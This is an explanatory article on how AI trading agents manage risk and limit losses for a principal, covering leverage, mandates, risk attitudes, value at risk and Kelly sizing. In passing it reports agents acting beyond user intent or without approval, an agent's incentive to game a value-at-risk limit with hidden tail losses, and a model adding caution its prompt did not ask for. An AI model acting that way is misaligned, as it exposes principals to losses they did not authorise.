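# How an AI agent should manage risk and limit losses on a principal's behalf

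## What does it mean for an AI agent to take risks on someone's behalf?

An AI agent is software built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can place an order with a broker, pay a supplier or book a flight. "Agent" here covers both the model and the software that lets it act, since either can cause a loss. When an agent acts with someone else's money, the person or organisation whose money is at stake is the *principal*. The principal's instructions on what the agent may do, for what purpose and at what risk are the *mandate*. Human brokers, fund managers and purchasing departments also work under mandates, and most of the vocabulary of risk comes from their work.

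An AI agent takes a risk on someone's behalf when it chooses for them among actions whose results nobody knows in advance. The principal keeps the gains and bears the losses, while the agent has no money of its own at stake.

### A 10,000-dollar account

Suppose a principal puts $10,000 into a brokerage account and tells an agent to trade with it. The agent buys 50 shares of a company at $100 each and leaves the other $5,000 in cash. The shares are a *position*, meaning a holding or commitment whose value can rise or fall. The *exposure* is how much the principal gains or loses when the price changes, here $50 for every 1% move. An agent can also take the opposite exposure by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The principal then loses money if the price rises.

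*Volatility* is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period. If the share has a daily volatility of 2% and its returns roughly follow a bell curve, it moves by less than 2% on about two days in three. On those days the account changes by less than 100 dollars, or 1% of the capital. When each day's return is independent of the last, volatility grows with the square root of time, so 2% a day comes to about 32% over a year of 252 trading days. Real prices make very large moves more often than a bell curve implies, so these figures understate the risk of very bad days.

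A volatile share can be a good or a bad trade. What decides that is the *edge*, the expected profit after all costs. Take a trade that wins 100 dollars with probability 55% and loses 100 dollars with probability 45%. Before costs it is worth

0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10 dollars.

If commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the fee for running the model add up to 4 dollars, the edge is 6 dollars. If they add up to 12 dollars, the edge is −2 dollars, and the agent loses money on average even though its forecast is right more often than not. The agent also has to estimate the 55%, and its estimate may be wrong.

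*Leverage* is the size of the positions divided by the capital that backs them. In the account so far, it is 0.5. With borrowed money or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and which often require only a deposit), the agent might hold 50,000 dollars of positions on the same 10,000 dollars, a leverage of 5. A 2% move against these positions would cost 1,000 dollars, or 10% of the capital, and a 20% move would cost all of it.

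In practice the account rarely gets all the way to zero in the agent's hands. The lender or exchange requires the remaining capital to stay above some fraction *m* of the position's value, and closes the position by force when it does not. This is *liquidation*. For an account that starts at leverage *L*, it comes after a price fall of

d = (1 − mL) / (L(1 − m)).

With *L* = 5 and *m* = 5%, that is a fall of 15.8%. If the price drops 16% one afternoon and recovers by the next morning, a principal without leverage is back where he started, while one with leverage has about 2,100 dollars left and no position to gain from the recovery. Leverage also rises as the price falls, even if the agent does nothing. After a 10% drop, 5,000 dollars of capital back a 45,000-dollar position, so the ratio has gone from 5 to 9. The price can also jump past the liquidation level, and the loss may then be larger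 than the formula implies.

A *drawdown* is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. If the principal puts in 10,000 dollars and the account grows to 12,000 and then drops to 9,000, the drawdown is 25%, although he has lost only 10% of what he put in. *Ruin* is a loss so large that the agent cannot continue.

Losses and gains of the same percentage do not cancel. After losing a fraction *D* of the capital, the account needs a gain of *D*/(1 − *D*) on what is left:

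| Loss | Capital left from 10,000 dollars | Gain needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 25% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 400% |

If an account falls from $10,000 to $5,000, it needs a 100% gain to recover, because half as much capital has to earn back the $5,000 lost. For the same reason, a 50% gain and a 50% loss, in either order, turn $10,000 into $7,500, even though the average return is zero. An agent that tries to get back to the old balance quickly can only do so by taking more risk with less money, which is called *loss-chasing*.

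### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds software that sends the model the mandate, the history so far and a list of tools, which are functions the software can run. The model's reply either names a tool and supplies its inputs or ends the turn. If the reply names a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until a reply ends the turn.

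*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes this loop as perceiving market information, storing experience, reasoning, executing trades and learning from the outcomes. It contrasts the loop with conventional quantitative models, which predict a price or a return. The difference matters for risk because a bad forecast loses money only when someone trades on it. A person using a forecasting model can ignore the forecast or bet very little, whereas a trading agent makes the forecast and also decides how much to bet.

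The tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page of the US brokerage app, make the loop concrete. One tool returns the portfolio's value and the money available for purchases. Another returns current prices for up to 20 shares. A third simulates an order and returns warnings, and others place an order, cancel it or look up its status. Suppose the agent in the example asks for the portfolio one morning and reads that its 50 shares now trade at 97 dollars, so the position is down 150 dollars. It then has to settle a number of things:

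- whether to look for more information first, such as news about the company
- whether to sell, hold or buy more, and how many shares
- whether to accept the current price or name a limit and risk that the order never fills
- whether to ask the principal before acting
- when to look at the account again

An agent also takes a risk when it holds a position. If it ends its turn without placing an order, the principal still owns $4,850 of shares. The risk between turns is easy to overlook. The model is not running then, so no one is watching a position left open overnight unless the software wakes the model or the broker already has an order.

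The history is the other part of the loop that affects risk, because each new choice depends on a text that contains the agent's earlier wins and losses and its explanations for them. If it misreads a balance on Monday and the error stays in the history, the agent will base Tuesday's trade on the wrong balance.

Researchers have mostly studied these loops on historical or simulated prices. Of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues count as complete trading agents with an empirical test, 47 included explicit transaction costs. For the other 33, it's hard to say whether the agent had an edge in the sense defined above, even if the test showed a profit.

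### What agents may do today

In 2026, several large brokers and exchanges connected such agents to real accounts. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services.

Robinhood was the first of the three companies described here to open its service. Robinhood (2026) announced on May 27 that customers can connect an agent of their own to a separate account, where it can spend only what the customer deposits. The agent can also read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The service began with shares, and the comparison site Finder notes that options and crypto have since been added. In late September, Robinhood built agents into the app itself for its roughly 29 million customers, with a choice of models from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. *Robinhood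 just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes how customers type instructions in plain English, from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to a "Loop", which can check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or run all night. Customers can choose whether the agent must ask before each trade.

On June 1, the global broker Interactive Brokers (2026) announced a connection to Anthropic's model Claude under which the client approves every trade. On October 21, it introduced a version that lets eligible clients have the AI submit stock and option orders without approving each one, inside a walled-off part of the account called an AI Partition. One of the company's sample instructions is to trim any position above 10% of the portfolio back to 8% each morning. That leaves the agent very little to interpret, while an instruction like "Look for opportunities overnight"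 leaves nearly everything to its judgment.

The crypto exchange Coinbase launched its service in June with trading in cryptocurrencies and derivatives, so an agent there can use leverage. The customer can confine the agent to an isolated portfolio or let it use the main account. In November the company added customer-set limits on trades and losses, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). Other firms are more cautious. Charles Schwab's pilot, described in *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server*, lets Claude prepare and place trades only with the client in the loop.

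How much people use all this is harder to establish, because the figures come from the companies. Roberts reports Robinhood's count of over 150,000 customers with agentic accounts, and agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. If those were all trades by these customers, each account would make about 200 a day, and the total would be almost three times the 10.7 million daily trades that Charles Schwab reports for its entire business. The number probably includes requests for prices and balances. The Block's *Binance Intelligence* cites research by Binance, another crypto exchange, which found that automated trades made up 3.14% of its volume in one week of October, though "automated" may well include older kinds of trading program. The available evidence suggests that agents are still a small but growing part of the market.

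Robinhood tells customers that they are responsible for every trade the agent places, including those it places without asking, and warns that agents can misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information. Roberts thinks it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong. The US brokerage regulator FINRA has named agents as a new area of risk, and The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* lists among the concerns that an agent may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended.

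### Budgets other than trading accounts

The same problem arises outside the stock market. Robinhood's May launch also included a virtual credit card for agents. The customer sets a spending limit and can choose to approve each purchase. One of Robinhood's sample tasks is buying a pair of sneakers once the price drops below $300. Agents can buy data and computing time in very small amounts through x402, a payment standard that Coinbase developed. Over 10,000 online merchants have adopted it, according to The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade*.

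Most of these trading terms also apply when the agent has 10,000 dollars to spend on advertising. A campaign that costs 500 dollars a day is a commitment with an uncertain return. It has an edge if the extra profit from new customers exceeds its cost, and the agent must decide each day whether to continue, expand or stop it. The terms also apply to a computing budget, since the agent may pay for a long calculation that turns out to be useless.

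The agent can usually sell a share near the last price and recover most of the money, but it can't recover what it has already spent on advertisements. It can also check a share's price every second, while the results of a campaign may take weeks to arrive, so a failing campaign is harder to recognise. But if the campaign's budget is prepaid and the agent has no credit, the loss can't exceed the budget.

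### Bad luck, bad decisions and faults in execution

The agent may have made no mistake even when the account is down. The trade with a 55% chance of winning is a good one at a cost of 4 dollars, but it still loses 45% of the time. Over ten independent trades like this, the agent will have more losers than winners in about 26% of cases, and over a hundred trades, in about 13%. One winning or losing week is therefore only weak evidence of whether a strategy has a small edge.

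A decision is bad if it was wrong given what the agent knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. For example, the trade may have had no expected profit after costs, the position may have been so large that an ordinary bad day would wipe out the account, or the mandate may not have allowed the trade. A bad decision can still make money. An agent that bets the whole 10,000 dollars on one coin toss at even odds will double the account half the time, and a principal who judges the agent by the balance will be pleased until it loses a bet.

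In a fault of execution, what happens in the account differs from what the agent decided. For example, the agent might decide to buy 50 shares, but the order goes out for 500. The broker would refuse the order for lack of funds if the account didn't allow borrowing, but the order would go through in an account that permits leverage of 5. The software might also resend an order after the connection fails, leaving the account with double the intended position. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot mistakenly sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. That looks like a fault of execution, but the distinction is hard to draw with a language model, because the model itself writes the amount into the order. One would have to check whether the agent had decided on a small sum and a different one went out, or whether it had reasoned its way to the large one.

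That check needs a record, and Robinhood offers part of one. Its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, which should catch a wrong quantity or a trade outside the instructions. The comparison can't separate bad luck from a bad decision, because that requires the odds and costs as the agent estimated them before the trade. An explanation written afterwards is a poor substitute. The agent needs the same estimates to review its own history. Without them, it could abandon a sound strategy after a few unlucky losses, or repeat a bad trade because it blamed the loss on luck.

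## Whose attitude to risk should the agent follow, and how should it be written down?

Two principals can agree about the odds of a trade, its costs and what the money is for, and still want their agents to act differently. If each were offered a coin toss that would turn 10,000 dollars into either 21,000 dollars or nothing, one might accept and the other refuse, even though the toss gains 500 dollars on average. They differ in their *risk attitude*, meaning how much weight a person gives to the possible losses and gains of an uncertain choice. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) argues that an AI agent can't act well for someone without knowing their risk attitude, even if it knows what they value and how likely each outcome is.

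A person who always picks the option with the highest expected value (the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability) is *risk neutral*. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer either. A *risk-averse* person gives up some expected value for more certainty, and a *risk-seeking* person gives some up for the chance of a large gain.

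Most people are risk averse most of the time. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury had people choose ten times between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the riskier one improving at each step. Depending on the condition, between 56% and 81% of them kept choosing the safer lottery after the riskier one had a higher expected value, and only 6% to 15% switched before it did. Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries whose prizes sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all were risk averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose.

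People avoid risk partly because each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Losing 10,000 dollars may mean missing the rent, while gaining 10,000 buys something less urgent. Some people also give extra weight to the worst outcome, or distrust odds they can't check. The same person's attitude can also differ between gains and losses. In one experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people who were cautious about gains were indifferent between losing 100 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 200, which is an average loss of 160. An agent that copied this attitude would accept a larger average loss for a chance of losing nothing.

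### Two models of caution

Economists usually explain risk aversion by *diminishing utility*. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a person, and each extra dollar adds less of it. The person then maximises expected utility,

EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ).

Suppose a principal with 10,000 dollars has the utility function u(w) = ln w, where w is wealth, and can take a coin toss that wins 200 dollars or loses 100. The expected value is 50 dollars. The *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the principal would accept instead, is

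√(10,200 × 9,900) − 10,000 ≈ 48.90 dollars.

The principal takes the bet. The utility curve is almost straight over such a small range, so risk aversion lowers the value of the toss by only about a dollar.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a different model, *risk-weighted expected utility*. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and starts from the worst, which the person is certain to get at least. It then adds each improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well:

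REU = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(P(at least x₃)) (u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's working example is r(p) = p², which shrinks the chance of every improvement. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply it to the same coin toss, with every dollar counting equally:

−100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25.

This time the principal refuses. An exponent above 1 makes a person risk averse, and one below 1 makes them risk seeking. The appendix to *Risk Alignment* describes this backwards, but its arithmetic is right. With an exponent of 2, the calculation gives the average of the worse outcome from two independent tries, and the worse of two tosses is a loss three times in four.

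A sharply bent utility curve can also make the principal refuse the toss, but with a strange consequence. If the curve has the same absolute risk aversion at every level of wealth, u(x) = −e^(−ax), and *a* is set so that the principal is only just unwilling to take the toss, then the principal must also refuse every coin toss that loses 145 dollars on tails, even if heads pays a billion.

The economist Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that no utility curve can fit. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. Each choice is whether to swap an 11% chance of 1 million for a 10% chance of 5 million, so someone who maximises expected utility can't refuse the swap in the first case and make it in the second. With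 r(p) = p², the two preferences are consistent as long as the person values 5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as 1 million.

Buchak's model also creates a problem for an agent that trades often. Each toss has a risk-weighted value of −25 on its own, so an agent that judges them one at a time refuses them all. A hundred independent tosses together are worth 5,000 dollars on average, with about one chance in 2,300 of an overall loss. Their combined risk-weighted value is roughly +4,150, so the same principal would want the whole series. The agent therefore has to know over what period the principal wants to judge the results.

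People's attitudes to small and large gambles tend to be inconsistent, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma notes in the abstract of her Global Priorities Institute seminar talk, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. Expected utility theory rules out this inconsistency but doesn't determine which attitude should change, so it doesn't settle which one the agent should follow.

### Is the agent a proxy or a tool?

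Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the right attitude to risk depends on the agent's relationship to the user. A *proxy* stands in for the user, as an attorney or a personal assistant does, and should be as cautious or bold as the user would be. An *off-the-shelf tool* is meant to produce good results, and its developer sets the risk attitude or offers a few to choose from.

This choice depends on why risk attitudes matter, and people disagree about that. Suppose an adviser bets a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot without asking, and wins. The client has lost nothing if he values caution only as a way to end up with enough money, but if he minds the risk itself, the adviser has harmed him even though his balance went up.

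A tool would let its user choose among set levels of risk, much like the menu of funds in an American workplace pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a Charles Schwab table of hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014, in which a conservative portfolio with 30% in shares returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive portfolio with 80% in shares returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. An investor can choose between them without knowing what a utility curve is. The menu doesn't include a portfolio made up entirely of shares.

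They lean towards tools, partly because the data on individual attitudes to risk are poor and partly because developers should be able to rule out reckless settings. This seems right for a trading account, because nobody who sells the agent 50 shares takes the order as a statement about the principal's character, as they might with an email. But a menu works only if the principal can see how each choice has performed in the past, and AI agents don't have long track records.

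### Three defaults and correlated losses

One reason to copy the principal's attitude to risk is that the money is the principal's. Another is that people trust an agent more when it takes about as much risk as they would. However, a saver who always picks the safe option will very likely retire with less than if he had taken some risk, and he may regret that more than he would have minded the risk.

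Correlation makes it harder for the agent to copy the principal's attitude to risk, because positions that are each acceptable can together carry too much risk. The agent therefore has to apply that attitude to the whole account. Suppose the principal is comfortable with a position whose daily volatility is 100 dollars, and the agent opens ten such positions. If their results are independent, the account's daily volatility is about 316 dollars. If all ten move together, it is 1,000 dollars.

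Buchak argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-avoidant one within reason. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the rear seatbelts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to make them late by getting the belts repaired. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that Buchak counts only the harm of losses. They argue that a client with an overcautious planner has lost a chance at something he values, and that treating this as a smaller harm already assumes risk aversion.

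The reply is convincing for long-term savings in broad funds but weaker for an agent that picks its own trades, because the agent's estimate of its edge may be wrong. If the agent has no edge, the principal gives up nothing by missing the trade.

A cautious default limits what each principal loses in a crash, but it can make the crash worse. If a million agents share a default and sell after the same fall, they push the price down further. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of what many fast, correlated systems can do.

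A developer with millions of users might prefer agents that are close to risk neutral. If each of a million principals takes a coin toss that wins 200 dollars or loses 100, and the tosses are independent, the average result is 50 dollars with a standard deviation of 15 cents. Across all the principals, refusing the toss gives up about 50 million dollars. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* includes trading agents among those that raise this problem. Her summary of the argument, LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), explains that under risk it can matter whether we frame a choice from one person's perspective or from everyone's together. This holds even if no agent's choice affects another's results.

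From one person's perspective, half of the principals have lost 100 dollars, and the winners don't compensate them. That may be acceptable if 100 dollars is a small sum for each of them and each gets many tosses. It also depends on independence. If σ is the standard deviation of one result and any two results have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average over *n* principals is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

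Here σ is 150 dollars. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is about 47 dollars instead of 15 cents, and adding more principals hardly reduces it. If all the agents buy the same share, ρ is close to 1 and the million tosses are in effect one toss, which wins 200 million dollars or loses 100 million. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news will probably make similar trades. Near risk-neutrality is therefore much better suited to choices such as which of two delivery firms to use for a cheap parcel than to trading.

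If nobody chooses an attitude to risk, the agent follows the model's own tendencies. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched from the gamble to the sure tokens when the sure amount was near 10, the gamble's expected value, whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 switched at about 8 when it chose for a human and about 9 when it chose for itself. Its answers also varied more than those of the other leading models when the researchers reworded the question.

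Both models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected value for certainty in gambles worth 10 dollars on average, and about 15% in gambles worth 10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8%. A principal who tries out an agent with a small account may therefore find that its attitude to risk changes when he hands over his savings.

In another test, the model managed a pension fund for teachers. In one sample answer, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6% a year over an even chance of 12% or 2%, although it had calculated that the gamble would earn more on average. Its stated reason was that a pension fund owes fixed payments and can't easily recover from a shortfall. A human trustee might well agree, but the prompt included nothing about what this fund owed. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that such explanations may not be what caused the choice. Their tests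 used only even odds, so the results reveal little about how models treat rare, very large losses.

### What the law asks of human agents

American law requires human trustees to invest other people's money prudently, not simply to copy the client's attitude to risk. Under section 2 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that most states have adopted, a trustee must invest as a prudent investor would, with reasonable care, skill and caution, in view of the trust's purposes and circumstances. Courts judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, so a volatile holding can be prudent if it balances the others. Section 8 rules out judging trustees by hindsight, so a loss caused by bad luck isn't treated as a bad decision. Section 1 lets the terms of the trust expand or restrict the rule, so the prudence standard applies where the written terms don't change it.

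Brokers who recommend investments have a different duty. FINRA's Rule 2111 requires them to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer's profile, which includes age, financial situation, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. A series of recommended trades must also not be excessive together, even if each would be suitable alone. Since 2020, recommendations to retail customers have instead come under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, which requires the broker to act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interests first.

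Risk tolerance is thus only one of the things the agent needs to know about a customer. A customer may be willing to lose 5,000 dollars but unable to afford it because the rent is due in June.

But these duties bind trustees and brokers. When a principal connects his own agent to his own account, as Robinhood's customers do, there may be nobody who owes him those duties. A human adviser can also question a client or refuse to help him put all his savings into crypto. An AI agent does this only if its developer or mandate provides for it, so the mandate has to cover much of what a good adviser would ask.

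### Finding out what the principal wants

A questionnaire about imaginary gambles is the obvious way to measure a principal's attitude to risk, but it works badly. Clatterbuck and colleagues review evidence that people are more cautious with real money than they expect to be. The result also depends on the method used. People behave more cautiously when they sell a lottery than when they buy one, and different methods even give different answers about which of two people is more cautious. Caution also varies with what is at stake, so someone who is relaxed about missing a flight may be very careful with a pension.

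Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks seems to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues put this question to about 22,000 Germans, and the answers were a fairly reliable measure of people's general attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using a scale from 0 to 10 to sort users into a few broad classes, which the agent then adjusts within one domain at a time. But an agent can't work out from a score of 7 out of 10 how many dollars it may lose.

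Past behaviour is useful evidence because the principal had real money at stake. A trading record shows what he bought, but not which alternatives he considered or whether he was happy with the result. It also includes mistakes, such as holding losing shares for too long, that he probably doesn't want the agent to repeat.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write a prompt for an AI agent. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received the choices, and another received the prompt. Both predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent with the prompt was right 71% of the time. Two past choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as it did with the prompt. Instructions that an AI wrote in the subjects' place did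 about as well as the full choice data, so the difficulty lies in putting an attitude into words.

When the subjects chose which of the two agents should decide for them, they picked the better one no more often than chance. The gap of three percentage points is small, and both agents got more than a quarter of the choices wrong, even though the lotteries had known odds. There is little reason to expect better in a market, where nobody knows the odds. The agent should probably collect both kinds of evidence and show the principal what they imply in dollars before any trade.

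Clatterbuck and colleagues also propose asking the user after a bad result. For instance, the agent could explain that the result had a 20% chance of happening and check whether the user still wants such decisions. This works only if the agent recorded the 20% estimate beforehand. A principal who has just lost money may also answer differently than he would a week later.

### Measuring a possible loss

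To put a limit on losses, the principal and the agent need a common measure. *Value at risk* at the 95% level is the loss that a position stays within with 95% probability over a stated period. *Expected shortfall* at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If *L* is the loss, with gains counted as negative losses, then

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α,

ES(α) = the average of VaR(u) for u between α and 1.

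The earlier account holds 5,000 dollars in shares with a daily volatility of 2%. If daily returns follow a bell curve with an average of zero, the one-day value at risk is about 165 dollars and the expected shortfall is about 206 dollars.

With a bell curve the two measures tell much the same story, but many trades don't have one. Take a trade that gains 1 with probability 97% and loses 30 with probability 3%. Its expected value is 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07. Since it makes money more than 95% of the time, its value at risk at the 95% level is −1, which is a gain. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 3% in which it loses 30 and another 2% in which it gains 1, so the expected shortfall is

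(0.03 × 30 − 0.02 × 1) / 0.05 = 17.6.

An agent that has to maximise profit under a value-at-risk limit has a reason to look for this kind of trade, because the limit doesn't count the loss.

Value at risk can also penalise spreading the risk. With two independent trades of this kind, the chance that neither loses is 94.1%, just under the 95% threshold, so the value at risk rises from −1 for one trade to 29 for the pair. The expected shortfall of the pair is about 29.6, less than twice the 17.6 for one trade, as one would hope with independent risks.

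Expected shortfall is the better limit for such trades, but it is only as accurate as the estimated probabilities. If the chance of the large loss is 4% instead of 3%, the trade loses 0.24 on average, and it would take a long record to tell which probability is right.

*Maximum drawdown* is the largest drawdown over a period, or the largest value of (M(t) − V(t)) / M(t), where V(t) is the account's value at time *t* and M(t) is its highest value up to then. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on the order of gains and losses, so it captures a long run of small losses that a one-day measure misses. But a later drawdown can exceed the past maximum. For example, an agent that makes the 97% trade once a day has about an even chance of winning its first 23 trades, and its maximum drawdown is zero until its first loss.

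### Writing the mandate

A principal who wants to turn an attitude into instructions can leave the utility curve out and write down amounts, dates and permissions. For the 10,000-dollar account, a mandate might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and horizon | Deposit on a flat in three years |
| Capital at stake | The 10,000 dollars in this account, with no borrowing |
| Largest tolerable loss | 1,500 dollars in total, and a one-day expected shortfall of at most 200 dollars at the 95% level |
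| Permitted instruments | Shares and funds on US exchanges, but no options, short sales or crypto |
| Where the mandate is silent | Add no exposure and ask the principal |

The horizon determines which trades the agent can judge together and how long the account has to recover from a loss. The shortfall limit restricts position size. With a daily volatility of 2%, the agent can hold at most about 4,850 dollars of shares, slightly less than the position in the example. If volatility doubles, the maximum falls to about 2,400 dollars. Both figures assume that returns follow a bell curve, so a careful agent would stay below them. Whether a trade justifies the maximum depends on its edge.

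The 1,500 dollar loss limit is harder to guarantee, because a price can jump past the level at which the agent meant to sell. The principal should know that the limit is a target unless the instruments themselves cap the loss.

No mandate covers everything. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the instruction didn't rule out. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only under extreme conditions. If the agent shares the principal's values, the principal must trust its beliefs totally, and if their values differ, the alignment must still be nearly perfect. The paper also shows that a capable agent with somewhat different values can be worth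 using when it reaches opportunities that a perfectly aligned one can't. Both results favour delegating a limited set of decisions and having the agent ask when the mandate doesn't cover a case.

Asking takes time, though, and the positions stay open while the agent waits. The principal could allow the agent to reduce exposure without asking, but should define exposure for the account as a whole. If two positions offset each other, selling one leaves the account with fewer positions but more risk. The mandate should also specify what the agent does with existing positions when the principal doesn't answer.

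## How large should a position be?

A mandate limits how much an agent may hold, but the agent shouldn't take the maximum on good and poor trades alike. It should choose the size of a trade as carefully as the trade itself, because it can lose most of an account on trades that each have a positive expected profit if it makes them too large.

If we leave out costs for now, the trade that wins with probability 55% is an even-money bet, so the agent either gains or loses the amount it stakes. The expected profit is 10% of the stake, so an agent that wants the highest expected balance should stake everything every time. After ten such bets, a 10,000-dollar account is worth 25,937 dollars on average. This average comes from a 0.25% chance of having 10.24 million dollars, and in the other 99.75% of cases the account is empty.

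### The Kelly fraction

In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how to maximise the growth rate of capital instead. Suppose the agent stakes the same fraction *f* of its capital each time, on a bet that pays *b* dollars of profit per dollar staked with probability *p*. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After *n* bets with *W* wins, the starting capital V₀ has become

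V = V₀ (1 + bf)^W (1 − f)^(n − W).

Over many bets the share of wins, W/n, approaches *p*, so the average log growth per bet approaches

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in log wealth from a single bet. It is largest where its derivative is zero:

pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f),

which gives the *Kelly fraction*

f* = (bp − (1 − p)) / b.

The numerator is the expected profit per dollar staked. For the even-money bet, *b* is 1 and the Kelly fraction is 0.55 − 0.45 = 10% of the capital. The table compares this stake with half and double the amount, first for a true chance of winning of 55% and then for 52%. The balances are medians after 100 bets, starting from $10,000.

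| Stake | Log growth per bet at 55% | Median balance | Log growth per bet at 52% | Median balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.375% | 14,550 | +0.075% | 10,780 |
| 10% | +0.501% | 16,500 | −0.101% | 9,040 |
| 20% | −0.014% | 9,860 | −1.230% | 2,920 |

On an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, doubling the Kelly stake reduces growth to about zero, while halving it keeps three quarters of the growth. For small stakes, growth is roughly μf − σ²f²/2, where f is the fraction of capital staked, μ is the expected profit per dollar staked and σ² is the variance of that profit. The gain rises in proportion to the stake, but the drag from volatility rises with its square, so an agent that stakes *c* times the Kelly fraction gets about c(2 − c) of the maximum growth.

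At the 20% stake, more than half of the accounts have lost money after 100 bets. The average balance does not reflect this, because a few very lucky accounts pull it up to about 72,000 dollars.

### When the edge is smaller than the agent thinks

The agent has to estimate the 55% chance. If the true chance is 52%, the best stake is 4%, and an agent that stakes 10% shrinks the principal's capital over time even though every bet has a positive expected profit. With a 5% stake, the capital still grows. More generally, an agent that stakes the full Kelly fraction loses capital over time if its true edge is less than about half of its estimate. Staking half the Kelly fraction lowers that threshold to about a quarter.

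An agent needs about 1,100 bets to tell whether its chance of winning is 55% or 52%, by the usual standard of two standard errors. At one trade a day, that takes more than four years, and the odds may well change in the meantime.

An agent's estimates tend to be too high for the trades it makes. If it searches thousands of possible trades and picks the ones with the best apparent edge, it will pick many whose edge it has overestimated. *Fractional Kelly*, staking a fixed part of the Kelly fraction such as a half or a quarter, is a rough correction for this. Uncertainty alone doesn't require a stake below Kelly's. If the agent thinks its chance of winning an even-money bet is equally likely to be 55% or 49%, it can use the average, 52%, and stake 4%.

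William Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, used two corrections, according to *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026). He staked a fraction of the Kelly amount, and he blended his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets. At fair odds, the two corrections have the same effect. Averaging an estimate of 55% with the market's 50% gives 52.5%, for which the Kelly fraction is 5%, half the stake for a 55% estimate. When betting has costs, blending may also remove the edge entirely, which leaves no reason to bet.

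The right stake is zero when a trade has no edge. If the 55% trade costs 4 dollars for every 100 dollars staked, it wins 96 or loses 104, and the Kelly formula puts 6.25% of the capital at risk. At a cost of 12 dollars, the formula gives a negative number, so the agent shouldn't trade. No staking scheme can make the expected profit positive, because the expected total profit is the sum of the stakes, each multiplied by a negative edge.

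### Samuelson's objection

The Kelly fraction is the best stake for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that not everyone has this utility function, and the principal may not. He accepted that a Kelly bettor who bets for long enough will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who always stakes a different fraction. But a person can reasonably care how much they lose in the cases where they fall behind.

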